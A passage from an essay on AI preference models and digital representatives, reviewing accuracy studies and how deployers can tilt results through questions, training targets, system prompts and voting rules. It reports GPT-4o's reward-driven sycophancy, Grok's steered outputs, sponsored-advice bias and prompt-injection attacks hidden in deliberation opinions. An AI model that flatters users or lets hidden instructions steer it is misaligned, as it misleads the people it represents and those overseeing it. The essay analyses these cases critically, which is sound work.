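A preference model is an AI system that predicts what a particular person or group would choose or say. A digital representative is a preference model that takes part in a decision on someone's behalf, for example by voting or arguing for them. With such a system, a guardian could learn about people who never write to him and ask questions that no pollster has asked. Accurate predictions would reduce s², the part of people's losses that comes from the guardian's ignorance. Researchers have tested this accuracy many times, and the results depend heavily on whether the model is predicting a population or an individual.

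### Building and scoring a model

To build a preference model, researchers collect information about a person, such as demographic facts, survey answers, past choices or an interview transcript. They give it to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible writing. The simplest method is prompting, in which they put the information in the model's instructions and tell it to answer as that person would. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of people's answers. The output may be a survey answer, a ranking, a written opinion or a vote.

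Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and the researchers held back the answers they wanted to predict. They have since revised the study to use Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. About one in ten of the answers appeared outright in the interviews, and for about four in ten the interviews contained information the model could reason from. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. For the rest, the model had only its general knowledge of what people tend to say.

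People's answers can change, so Park and colleagues asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later. The second answers matched the first 79.5% of the time. Normalised accuracy is the model's success rate divided by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recounts that an earlier version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 0.83 for models given the interview and 0.86 for models also given survey answers. Figures like these made models of particular people, usually called "digital twins", seem nearly as good as the people themselves.

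But models given only demographic facts scored 0.74 in the same version. Most people answer many questions alike, so a model can score well without any information about the person. In the revised study, choosing the sample's most common answer to every question is right 59.3% of the time. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that figure and people's own consistency each method closes.

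| What the prediction uses | Correct (%) | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8 | 0.92 | 67 |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2 | 0.95 | 79 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 1.00 | 100 |

Demographic facts add almost nothing, while a long interview closes half the gap. The fine-tuned model did best, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. A guardian who has already asked a thousand people a question has less need of a model.

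Even a normalised accuracy of 1 leaves room for improvement. Someone who would say yes eight times out of ten agrees with her own earlier answer only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes for her is right 80% of the time. The table therefore understates how far the models are from the best possible prediction.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Predicting someone's attitudes from her other attitudes is a fairly easy test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. These people's digital twins had earlier reached a normalised accuracy of 0.88. The researchers invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and put the same questions to each person's twin.

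They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 gets 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
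| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins built from a short list of demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation more than the demographic facts did, but a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were modeled on.

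In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the simulations with interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often (73% of the time) than with a simulation that had no information about her (64%). A better underlying model may explain part of the difference from the results of Peng and colleagues, who mostly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. But they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and nothing they tried raised the correlation above about 0.23. The kind of question probably matters more. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, interviews and surveys did not help Park and colleagues predict what people did with real money in economic games, where guessing the average for everyone worked just as well. This is a problem for political uses, because a legislature often has to decide something its constituents have never considered, and Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions.

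### Groups, and the minorities inside them

A model can describe a group well while misjudging its members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling predicted answers among the people in a study would leave the average unchanged, but the predictions would then carry no information about any individual. Digital twins, which are LLM simulations of specific people, can come close to this. In one experiment on how framing affects choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among humans and 0.94 among their twins. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The median correlation across 12 experiments was 0.028.

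Such errors may not matter to a legislator who only wants to know what his district thinks. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts the opinions of European groups without interviewing anyone. On opinion surveys, about 6% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, and the model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time. On questions kept out of training, the error was 4.5%. Assuming that every group matched the national figure gave an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from information about the country rather than the group.

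Some models barely distinguish between groups. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and racial attributes had the least effect. Other models exaggerate the differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated respondents. The results depend on the model and on how researchers ask. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models can make a group look more divided than it is when researchers ask directly for its spread of opinion. It also found that models predicted average opinion best for moderates and less well towards both extremes.

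Models that treat everyone alike and models that stereotype both misrepresent people who disagree with most of their own group. The first kind gives a dissenting conservative the typical national answer, and the second gives him the typical conservative answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models often overstate how common the main opinion in a subgroup is, so that minority views within it shrink or disappear. The problem also affects models that only summarise what people have written. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each question and asked the writers whether theirs was a minority view. Every model in the study represented those who said yes less well than the rest.

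Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Better information can help. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, combining interviews and surveys cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7 and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6, which is no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answer. But interviews alone widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. A guardian can look for such errors by comparing predicted and reported votes for each group, as *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) proposes for racial and ethnic groups. Someone who never gives the long interview will still get a prediction based on demographics, even if the technology could have made a better one with it.

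### Standing in for someone

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) require only that a digital representative lead the group to the same outcome as the person it represents would have. A perfect clone, which says exactly what the person would in every situation, meets this standard, but they prove that other representatives can too, since some of what people say has no effect on the outcome. They measure how far a representative falls short by the largest difference it makes to the participants' expected payoffs under any of the decision procedures considered.

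They tested the idea on records from 2,290 people in Britain, who had taken part in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, everyone wrote a critique of it, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers replaced these critiques with model-written ones. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model without fine-tuning wrote a critique questioning whether the tax should exist at all, while the fine-tuned version wrote one that accepted the tax and gave nearly the same warning. When fine-tuned models wrote the critiques, the final statements were worth about as much to the participants as the originals, but this result relies on another model's estimates of how much each person would agree with the new statements, which no participant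 judged.

When a model without fine-tuning replaced even one person's critique, the estimated value of the final statement to that person fell significantly. But a second AI judge rated the final statements about equally similar to the originals whichever model had written that critique. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. A dissenter whose critique is ignored would get the same outcome from a good representative, a bad one or none, so a test based on outcomes would pass all three. The definition is meant to be applied across several procedures, which would catch this, but the experiment used only one. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of human accountability.

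*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) considers a more ambitious use. In augmented democracy, software agents would take part in far more decisions than their owners have time for. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Six fine-tuned models, small by current standards, predicted choices that volunteers had not yet made. They tended to do better than a rule that assumes everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side. That rule is easy to beat if people have mixed views, but election winners have little more information about what voters want. Adding the predictions to a random sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of what all the volunteers wanted than the sample alone.

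People who abstain seem to have the most to gain from a representative. In Aarau, a Swiss town that let residents vote on which local projects to fund, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible voters took part, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections to test the effect of AI voting for people who abstain. The AI's predictions matched human choices better on simple ballots than on complicated ones. The effect of wrong predictions also depended on how the votes were counted. The study favours equal shares, a rule that divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. An earlier version, *Generative AI voting* (2024), reports a case in which 126 of 252 voters abstained. When AI represented 94 of them, equal shares recovered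 up to 50% more of the consistency lost to low turnout than a random control did.

Testing a preference model requires people whose choices are on record, and real abstainers may differ from them. *Fair Voting Methods* lists low trust among the reasons people abstain. Someone who abstains because she distrusts the process may not want anybody to vote in her name, and a representative that did so would misread the one opinion she had made clear.

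### What happened on Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of real users, and reports what its first users did. An agent interviews each new user and keeps a written memory of her views, and she decides how often it should join new discussions. Each time, the agent joins the open discussions for which it judges its memory sufficient, writes an opinion for her and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. It can also propose a statement of its own. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs by how many agents rank one above the other. The user may never know that the discussion took place. She can also send her agent to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her on that topic first.

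By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, using a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The average was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for 33 that followed a fresh interview. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity was probably not specific to one model.

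On Habermolt, agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15), although we might expect an agent that knows more about its user to write a more distinctive opinion.

These figures do not prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. There were only thirty-three opinions, and people who complete an interview about a topic may have stronger views on it than others do. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithfulness, and they did not compare the opinions with what users would have written themselves. But the pattern fits Peng and colleagues' finding that twins stay close to the model's own answers. It also suggests that a few questions about the issue are more useful than a long file on the person.

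Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In Kalla and Porter's experiment, 89% of state legislators never opened free data on their constituents, and people may be no more eager to check on their representatives.

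A correction changes what the agent writes in future but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The more discussions an agent has joined, the more old mistakes its user has to find by hand. The site also does not record whether a user made a change because the agent was wrong or because she had changed her mind.

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten discussions. Two AI judges rated Habermolt's the most representative, though rather vague. But the judges worked from the agents' memories and opinions, so if those opinions had all drifted towards the model's usual answer, a bland version of that answer would have scored well.

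### What people choose to tell it

Interviewing people afresh before each decision would use up the time that a representative is supposed to save. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, work out mathematically what people would do about this. Two people each have a preference θ on a single scale, and each decides how much to tell an AI representative that starts from a default view, μ. On average the representative takes the position

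λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person discloses more. The group's decision is the average of the two positions. Each person loses the square of the distance between the decision and her own preference, and also bears a cost of disclosure, in effort or lost privacy, which becomes infinite as disclosure becomes complete. Nobody therefore tells the representative everything.

Suppose the default is 0 and both people want 3. With the cost function the researchers use in their simulations, each discloses enough to make λ two thirds, so both representatives argue for 2 and the decision is 2. The two people agree completely but do not get what they want, because each relies on the other to do some of the explaining. Now suppose one wants 3 and the other wants −3. Each discloses more, raising λ to eight ninths, to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is 0,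 the same as if they had taken part in person.

The group as a whole never gets a better decision through representatives than by taking part directly, though it may save enough effort to make up for that. The distribution of the losses is more worrying. Someone whose views are near the default can get a decision closer to her wishes than if she had taken part herself, because the others' representatives drift towards her views. In a large group, one person's disclosures would hardly affect the result, so by the same logic she would have even less reason to explain her views. A minority that shares an unusual view would suffer most.

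This theory is about two people who know each other's preferences, and nobody has tested it on a platform like Habermolt. It does not depend on anyone lying, whereas buyers in the licence example gained by pretending to be poorer. A user who expected a seller to see her answers would have both reasons to hold back.

### How much ignorance remains

Some of the preferences a guardian would like to know have not formed yet. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues changed one answer in five within two weeks. Part of that is carelessness, but some of them had probably not made up their minds. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, suggests an AI representative that asks its owner whenever it is unsure. That would be better than a legislator who guesses. But the excerpt also argues, much as Mansbridge did, that people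 form their preferences partly by debating them, so an agent that debates in its owner's place may faithfully defend an opinion she would have dropped.

An accurate prediction of someone's preference can still be wrong about her interests. In the tax model, t was what people would choose if they knew everything relevant, but a good preference model reproduces their mistakes. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had the opposite fault, since they tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people did not. This extra knowledge doesn't necessarily make a twin a better judge of its owner's interests. The twins were also more willing than their owners to accept hiring by algorithm and thought online targeting less intrusive, and neither opinion follows from knowing more facts. Nobody has a record of what these people would want if they were fully informed, so no test can separate the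 effect of the twin's extra knowledge from opinions that come from the model.

The models should greatly reduce a guardian's ignorance of what a population thinks. American politicians surveyed by Broockman and Skovron misjudged support for seven policies by about 14 percentage points on average. If only 6% of predicted answers are in the wrong place, predicted support for a policy cannot be off by more than about 6 points. This comparison is rough because the places and questions differ. Much of the gain would also come from the surveys behind the model, which a politician could have read himself.

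The case for using these models to represent individuals is weaker. On familiar attitudes, a model given a two-hour interview with a person closes about half the gap between a generic guess and the person's own consistency in repeating their answers. On unfamiliar questions, a model given hundreds of the person's answers predicts barely better than one given only demographics. An agent that scanned every Senate amendment might have raised the Confederate flag patent unprompted, because the objection to it was easy to foresee. In less obvious cases, the agent would be relying on its weakest kind of prediction.

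Models lean towards a default, so their remaining errors will not cancel out as random errors do. They are most wrong about the people furthest from the default, and wrong in the same direction for everyone on the same side of it. In the formula, s² may be small for a prosperous moderate and large for a poor person with strong opinions and little schooling. A guardian who trusted the model would also have less reason to ask the poor person what she wants.

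## Where the interests of whoever runs the model enter

A preference model has no income or office at stake and gains nothing from a heavy tax, so a guardian who follows its predictions might seem to have removed conflicts of interest as well as ignorance. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) comes close to claiming this. It concerns people who own shares through mutual funds, which pool many investors' money. The funds' managers cast the votes that come with the shares, often with little idea of what each investor would want. Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative for every investor, trained on that investor's stated preferences, and describe such representatives as "cheap, instantaneous, scalable, and incorruptible".

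The claim looks good beside the alternatives. When Vanguard, a large fund company, let investors pick from a menu of voting policies, only 2% of those eligible opted in. Another proposal would have about 150 randomly chosen investors write guidelines for the managers, but Fulay and colleagues worry that powerful companies could capture such an assembly. A company can offer a job to an assembly member but not to a language model. Investigators can also ask a model the same question twice with one detail changed, which gives them a better chance of finding out why it answered as it did.

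In the earlier formula, b belongs to whoever sets the policy. A preference model supplies only m, the estimate of what people want. The deployer, meaning the company, government or other body that runs the model and sets its terms, still chooses x. If the deployer also controls how the model arrives at m, it can add its own interest there, and people will mistake the result for their own wishes. Corrupting one model may be easier than corrupting an assembly, because a single change alters every investor's vote at once. Fulay and colleagues mention "risks of algorithmic manipulation or capture".

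Albania's government made the same claim about a real system. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and a role in awarding public contracts. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW. Diella's recorded speech to parliament included the line that it had no personal ambitions or interests, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. But the people at the state agency that built and runs Diella do have interests, and prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

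Nobody has produced evidence that the officials misused Diella itself, and the accusations against them are still unproven. Nearly a year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development, so there may have been little to misuse. The case matters mainly because the avatar truthfully said it had no interests, yet this gave Albanians no protection against the people who would decide which bids it saw and how it scored them. A decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, as Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for any decisions Diella made.

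An investigator can test whether a representative is incorruptible by holding people's preferences constant, changing only what the deployer stands to gain, and seeing whether the result changes. The earlier test for a knowledge failure instead changed what the guardian knew and left his interests alone. Suppose a fund company wins a contract to manage a firm's pension plan, and its AI representatives start supporting the firm's directors more often, although investors' opinions have not changed. The fund's interest has then affected the result, but the test does not show where, and a deployer can tilt the result in many places.

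### The questions and the training target

The deployer decides what to ask people. Fulay and colleagues recommend that funds collect investors' general background and specific policy preferences, and ask in advance about themes likely to come up, such as climate policy. A fund that dislikes opposing company directors could ask investors at length about the climate and never about directors' pay. Everything in the investors' files would be true, but when a vote on pay came up, the model would have to predict their views without any answers on the subject. Tests of digital twins suggest that its predictions would stay close to its default.

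Somebody could detect such an omission by comparing the subjects of the questions with the subjects of the votes, or by asking a sample of investors about pay and comparing their answers with the predictions. Gaps left by carelessness should be spread across all subjects, so gaps that cluster where the deployer has most at stake are more suspicious, though a few could easily cluster there by chance.

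The deployer, or the developer that supplies its model, also decides what to reward in training. A digital representative should learn to match its owner's choices. But whether people like the product is easier to measure and matters more to a company that needs them to come back. The two targets can differ, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy in an AI model as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

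OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

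Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on those users' reactions. Two days after the release, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

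OpenAI reversed its decision within days of learning what the update did, as a guardian with a knowledge failure would. But its ignorance came partly from what it had chosen to measure, and when the measurements conflicted with its testers' doubts, it trusted the measurements. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That target is better, but people can be satisfied for years with advice that harms them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted the model to flatter people, though outsiders cannot check how the company weighted the signals.

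The same drift would be harder to notice in a representative. Fulay and colleagues want AI representatives to explain their votes to investors, who would correct any mistakes. If the deployer trained the model on investors' approval of those explanations, the model would get better at writing explanations they approve of. An investor who would have opposed a merger might read a friendly, plausible explanation of her representative's vote for it and approve. Approval would rise even as the votes matched investors' views less closely. Comparing the model's predictions with choices people made before seeing its answers would reveal the drift that the approval figures hide.

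Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. Such predictions would give a deployer its best excuse for serving its own interests. Whenever its model departed from her stated opinion, the deployer could claim that she would agree on reflection, and she would have no record to refute it with. Fulay and colleagues recognise the danger of imposing a single "correct" preference, and suggest showing people the predicted opinion and letting them accept or reject it. That would help, provided the deployer's argument for the predicted opinion is not too persuasive.

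### Standing instructions

Deployers also steer models with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see. Changing it takes minutes and affects everyone at once. A government that ran digital representatives could add a line telling the model to assume that a person prefers lower spending whenever her file is unclear. People with detailed files would see no difference, but everyone else's representative would tend to favor the government's position.

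On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had made it give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's internal policies. VentureBeat noted that the statement was vague about who was responsible. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

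Whoever edited the prompt steered Grok on purpose, even if xAI's managers knew nothing about it. Users would have received the same answers whether the edit came from the company or from one employee with access, so a deployer's good intentions protect people only if the deployer also controls its staff. xAI promised that employees could no longer change the prompt without review.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI instead blamed a code update on the night of 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions that stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific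 behavior'*. One of those instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to KEYT.

Both changes may have contributed. xAI chose the looser tone deliberately, but it presumably did not want its product praising Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A deliberate instruction can therefore do much more than its author intended.

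Publishing the prompt only partly lets outsiders check for this kind of steering. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the wording about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to the public record by hand. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing their chatbots' prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's published prompts do not cover its API, which other organisations use to build products on its models. A government or fund company building digital representatives would probably use such a channel and write its own instructions, which outsiders would see only if it chose to publish them.

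Grok's steering came to light because it was so crude that users who asked about other subjects got answers about South Africa. An instruction about lower spending would be harder to notice, because the answers would seem sensible but be slightly wrong for many people. To find it, an investigator would run the same files through the model with and without the deployer's instructions, and check whether the answers for people with opposite views had all shifted in the same direction.

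*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) compared chatbots instructed to work personalised advertisements into their answers with the same models without that instruction. The instruction lowered performance on some standard tests by only about 2%. A chatbot can therefore serve an advertiser and still pass the general ability tests that a buyer might rely on, so only a test aimed at the conflict of interest is likely to detect it.

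*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments from an earlier paper on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. The researchers ran into three silent errors that the original paper's description had not ruled out, which suggests that measured rates of bias depend on details of the set-up. They still reproduced one of the paper's central estimates to within four percentage points. They also found that a user could remove the sponsor's advantage on every model by adding a request of about thirty tokens, or a couple of dozen words, but the request did not protect users from harmful sponsored products.

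This is mostly good news for someone talking to a chatbot. The models could evidently give a fair comparison when a user insisted on one, so the sponsor's place in their instructions had tilted their advice. But a digital representative is meant to act in its owner's absence, and she cannot insist on a fair comparison in a decision she doesn't know is being made.

### Steering and drift

These cases involve two processes, steering and drift. In steering, someone decides what result they want and arranges for the model to produce it, as whoever edited Grok's prompt in May did. In drift, the deployer chooses a target, such as positive ratings or revenue, and the model's answers move in whatever direction raises it, without anyone choosing the result. GPT-4o became flattering this way. Sponsored advice can be either, since a company may sell a recommendation outright or may reward whichever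 answers earn the most without asking why.

Steering and drift leave different evidence. Steering usually requires an instruction, an edit or a payment, and an investigator with access to the deployer's records may find one. Nobody orders drift, so an investigator would have to examine which answers the training target favoured. The deployer's later conduct also helps to distinguish them. A deployer that discovers drift and corrects it against its own interests was probably ignorant of it before. If it instead chooses to keep the target because it benefits, the harm is an incentive failure from then on.

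Commercial pressure can also affect some people more than others. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how a monopoly platform would combine advertising with subscriptions, OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and people could avoid it by paying for a better plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. An advertisement beside an answer does not have to change the answer, but *Monetizing Intelligence* allows that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well. If companies sold digital representatives on similar terms, poorer people would have the representatives with the largest conflicts of interest. Digital twins also tend to predict poorer people less accurately, so the same people could suffer more from both knowledge and incentive failures.

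These cases show that instructions and training targets can turn a language model's answers against the people using it. None of the chatbots was voting for anyone, so the cases don't show how often deployers would do this to a model acting as a political representative. Some of the pressure would be weaker in politics, since a government running such a system would not need to sell advertising. But misuse would often be harder to detect. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and Grok posted in public, so complaints reached both companies within days. Far fewer people would follow a representative's votes on a drainage scheme.

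The nearest evidence from politics concerns attacks by outsiders. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment in deliberation to simulate people hiding instructions to the AI system in their written opinions. These attacks can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the statement the system writes for the group. Their success depends on how evenly opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. He also tested defences, including training that improves the system's reasoning. These defences depend on the operator wanting an honest result, since an operator who didn't could leave them switched off or write the hidden instructions itself.

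### One set of preferences, three winners

Suppose that a town's deployer has done everything right so far. It asked fair questions, trained the model on people's real choices and gave it neutral instructions, and every prediction is correct. The town must choose between plans A, B and C for a piece of land. The residents' preferences are:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
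|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | B | A |

If the deployer counts first choices, A wins with 40%, although the other 60% of residents like it least. If the deployer compares the plans in pairs, B wins, beating A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%. If the deployer leaves B off the list, C wins, beating A by 60% to 40%, although 75% of residents prefer B to C.

Each winner is the correct result of a procedure that a deployer could defend in public. Many countries elect their legislators by counting first choices. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, is based on comparing plans in pairs. Officials often leave plans off lists because the plans are too expensive or arrived too late. So whoever sets the procedure can choose the winner, and s² is zero throughout.

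The deployer has more control over some of the three outcomes than others. If B is on the list, it wins under most common rules, such as eliminating the plan with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes, or giving two points to each resident's favourite and one to her second choice. A deployer that wanted A would need the town to accept counting only first choices. One that wanted C would have to keep B off the list, because C loses to B head to head and comes last on first choices.

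Officials have always been able to manipulate lists and rules, but before an ordinary vote they have to guess the effect. Someone who removes B to help A would elect C instead. With an accurate preference model, a deployer can try every list and rule in private, then announce whichever procedure gives the result it wants. Better predictions make this safer for the deployer, just as better knowledge of buyers helped the licence seller charge more.

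Someone has to choose a rule for counting the predicted rankings, and every rule helps someone, so choosing one is not a sign of bad faith. The timing of the choice matters more. A deployer that fixed its rule before it had any predictions could not have chosen it to produce a particular winner. If it changed rules from one decision to the next, and each change produced the result the deployer was known to favour, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Anyone with the full set of predicted rankings could recount them under other rules and see how much the result depended on the choice.

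A missing option is harder to spot, because the records contain no rankings of a plan nobody was asked to rank. The omission would show if residents could add their own plans, as agents on Habermolt can propose statements. Otherwise, someone outside the process has to remember that B existed.

Smaller technical choices can also reverse a result. In the design by Fulay and colleagues, the model estimates the probability that each investor supports a proposal, and the fund can either round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up or add them unrounded. Suppose investors with 60% of the money each have a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, and the rest each have a 10% chance. After rounding, the first group all count as yes and the others as no, so the proposal has 60% support. Without rounding, support is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10%, or 37%.

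The unrounded figure better predicts how investors would vote, weighted by the money each has invested. But rounding gives the most likely answer for each individual, so a fund could honestly say that the rounded version represents every investor more accurately, and few investors would think to ask about the rounding.

Once the fund has totalled its investors' predicted preferences, it decides whether to split its votes in the same proportions or cast them all with the majority. Suppose a fund holds 10% of a company's shares and its investors favour a proposal by 55% to 45%. Splitting the votes gives the proposal a net gain of 1% of the company's votes, while voting with the majority gives it 10%. A fund allowed to choose after seeing the total could magnify the majorities it liked and dilute the others, and every vote it cast would still have some support in its investors' predicted preferences.

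### Obeying the result and keeping the profile

The deployer may also ignore the model's predictions. Fulay and colleagues assume that the fund would follow its investors' predicted preferences, but a town or ministry might treat such predictions only as advice. There are good reasons to let a human overrule a model that gets a fifth or a quarter of people's answers wrong, but this also lets a guardian use the model when its predictions match his view and dismiss it as unreliable when they don't.

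Suppose that over twenty decisions the model's predictions support what the guardian already wanted in ten cases and oppose it in ten. He follows all ten that support him and four of the others. He can truthfully say that he followed people's predicted wishes in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%, but he got his own way in 16. An investigator who separated the two groups would see that he followed every prediction that supported him and only 40% of those that opposed him. A guardian who overruled the model only because of its errors would probably have done so at similar rates in both groups, unless the model was less accurate on the subjects where its predictions opposed what he wanted.

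A deployer might do none of this, obey every result, and still use what it has learned for something else. To represent a person well, a model needs a long record of her circumstances, opinions and past choices, which advertisers would also value. *Monetizing Intelligence* similarly argues that a more capable chatbot understands a user's requirements better and so provides better information for matching advertisements to her. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns that if advertisers bid on individual questions or even parts of an answer, they might gain access to people's sensitive messages.

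In politics, a party could use the profile to decide whom to court and whom to ignore. The secret ballot hides how someone voted, but it doesn't hide a prediction of how she would vote, and a model that represents her has to contain such a prediction. A government with access to it could infer her vote without seeing her ballot.

Comparisons that reveal a tilted result would not detect this use of people's answers, because the result may be perfectly faithful. An investigator could create test profiles with distinctive invented details and watch for matching advertisements, letters or visits, but this could miss a deployer that waits years to use the details or passes them to someone else. Even without proof, someone who suspects that her answers will reach an advertiser or a ministry will hold some of them back, as the Chinese villagers hid their grain, and her representative will then argue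 for her as if she were more ordinary than she is.

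## Ways to hold the operator of a preference model to account

Someone who withholds answers from a deployer she distrusts punishes it a little by making its profile of her less valuable, but she also ends up with a worse representative. Voters can remove a legislator while losing almost nothing themselves, and the evidence from women's suffrage and the Voting Rights Act suggests that this power changes what legislators do. Deployers seldom face a similar threat. Researchers, lawyers and programmers have proposed substitutes. To judge them, we need to know who can penalize a disloyal deployer, what evidence that person needs, and how the deployer could avoid the penalty.

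### Owning the agent

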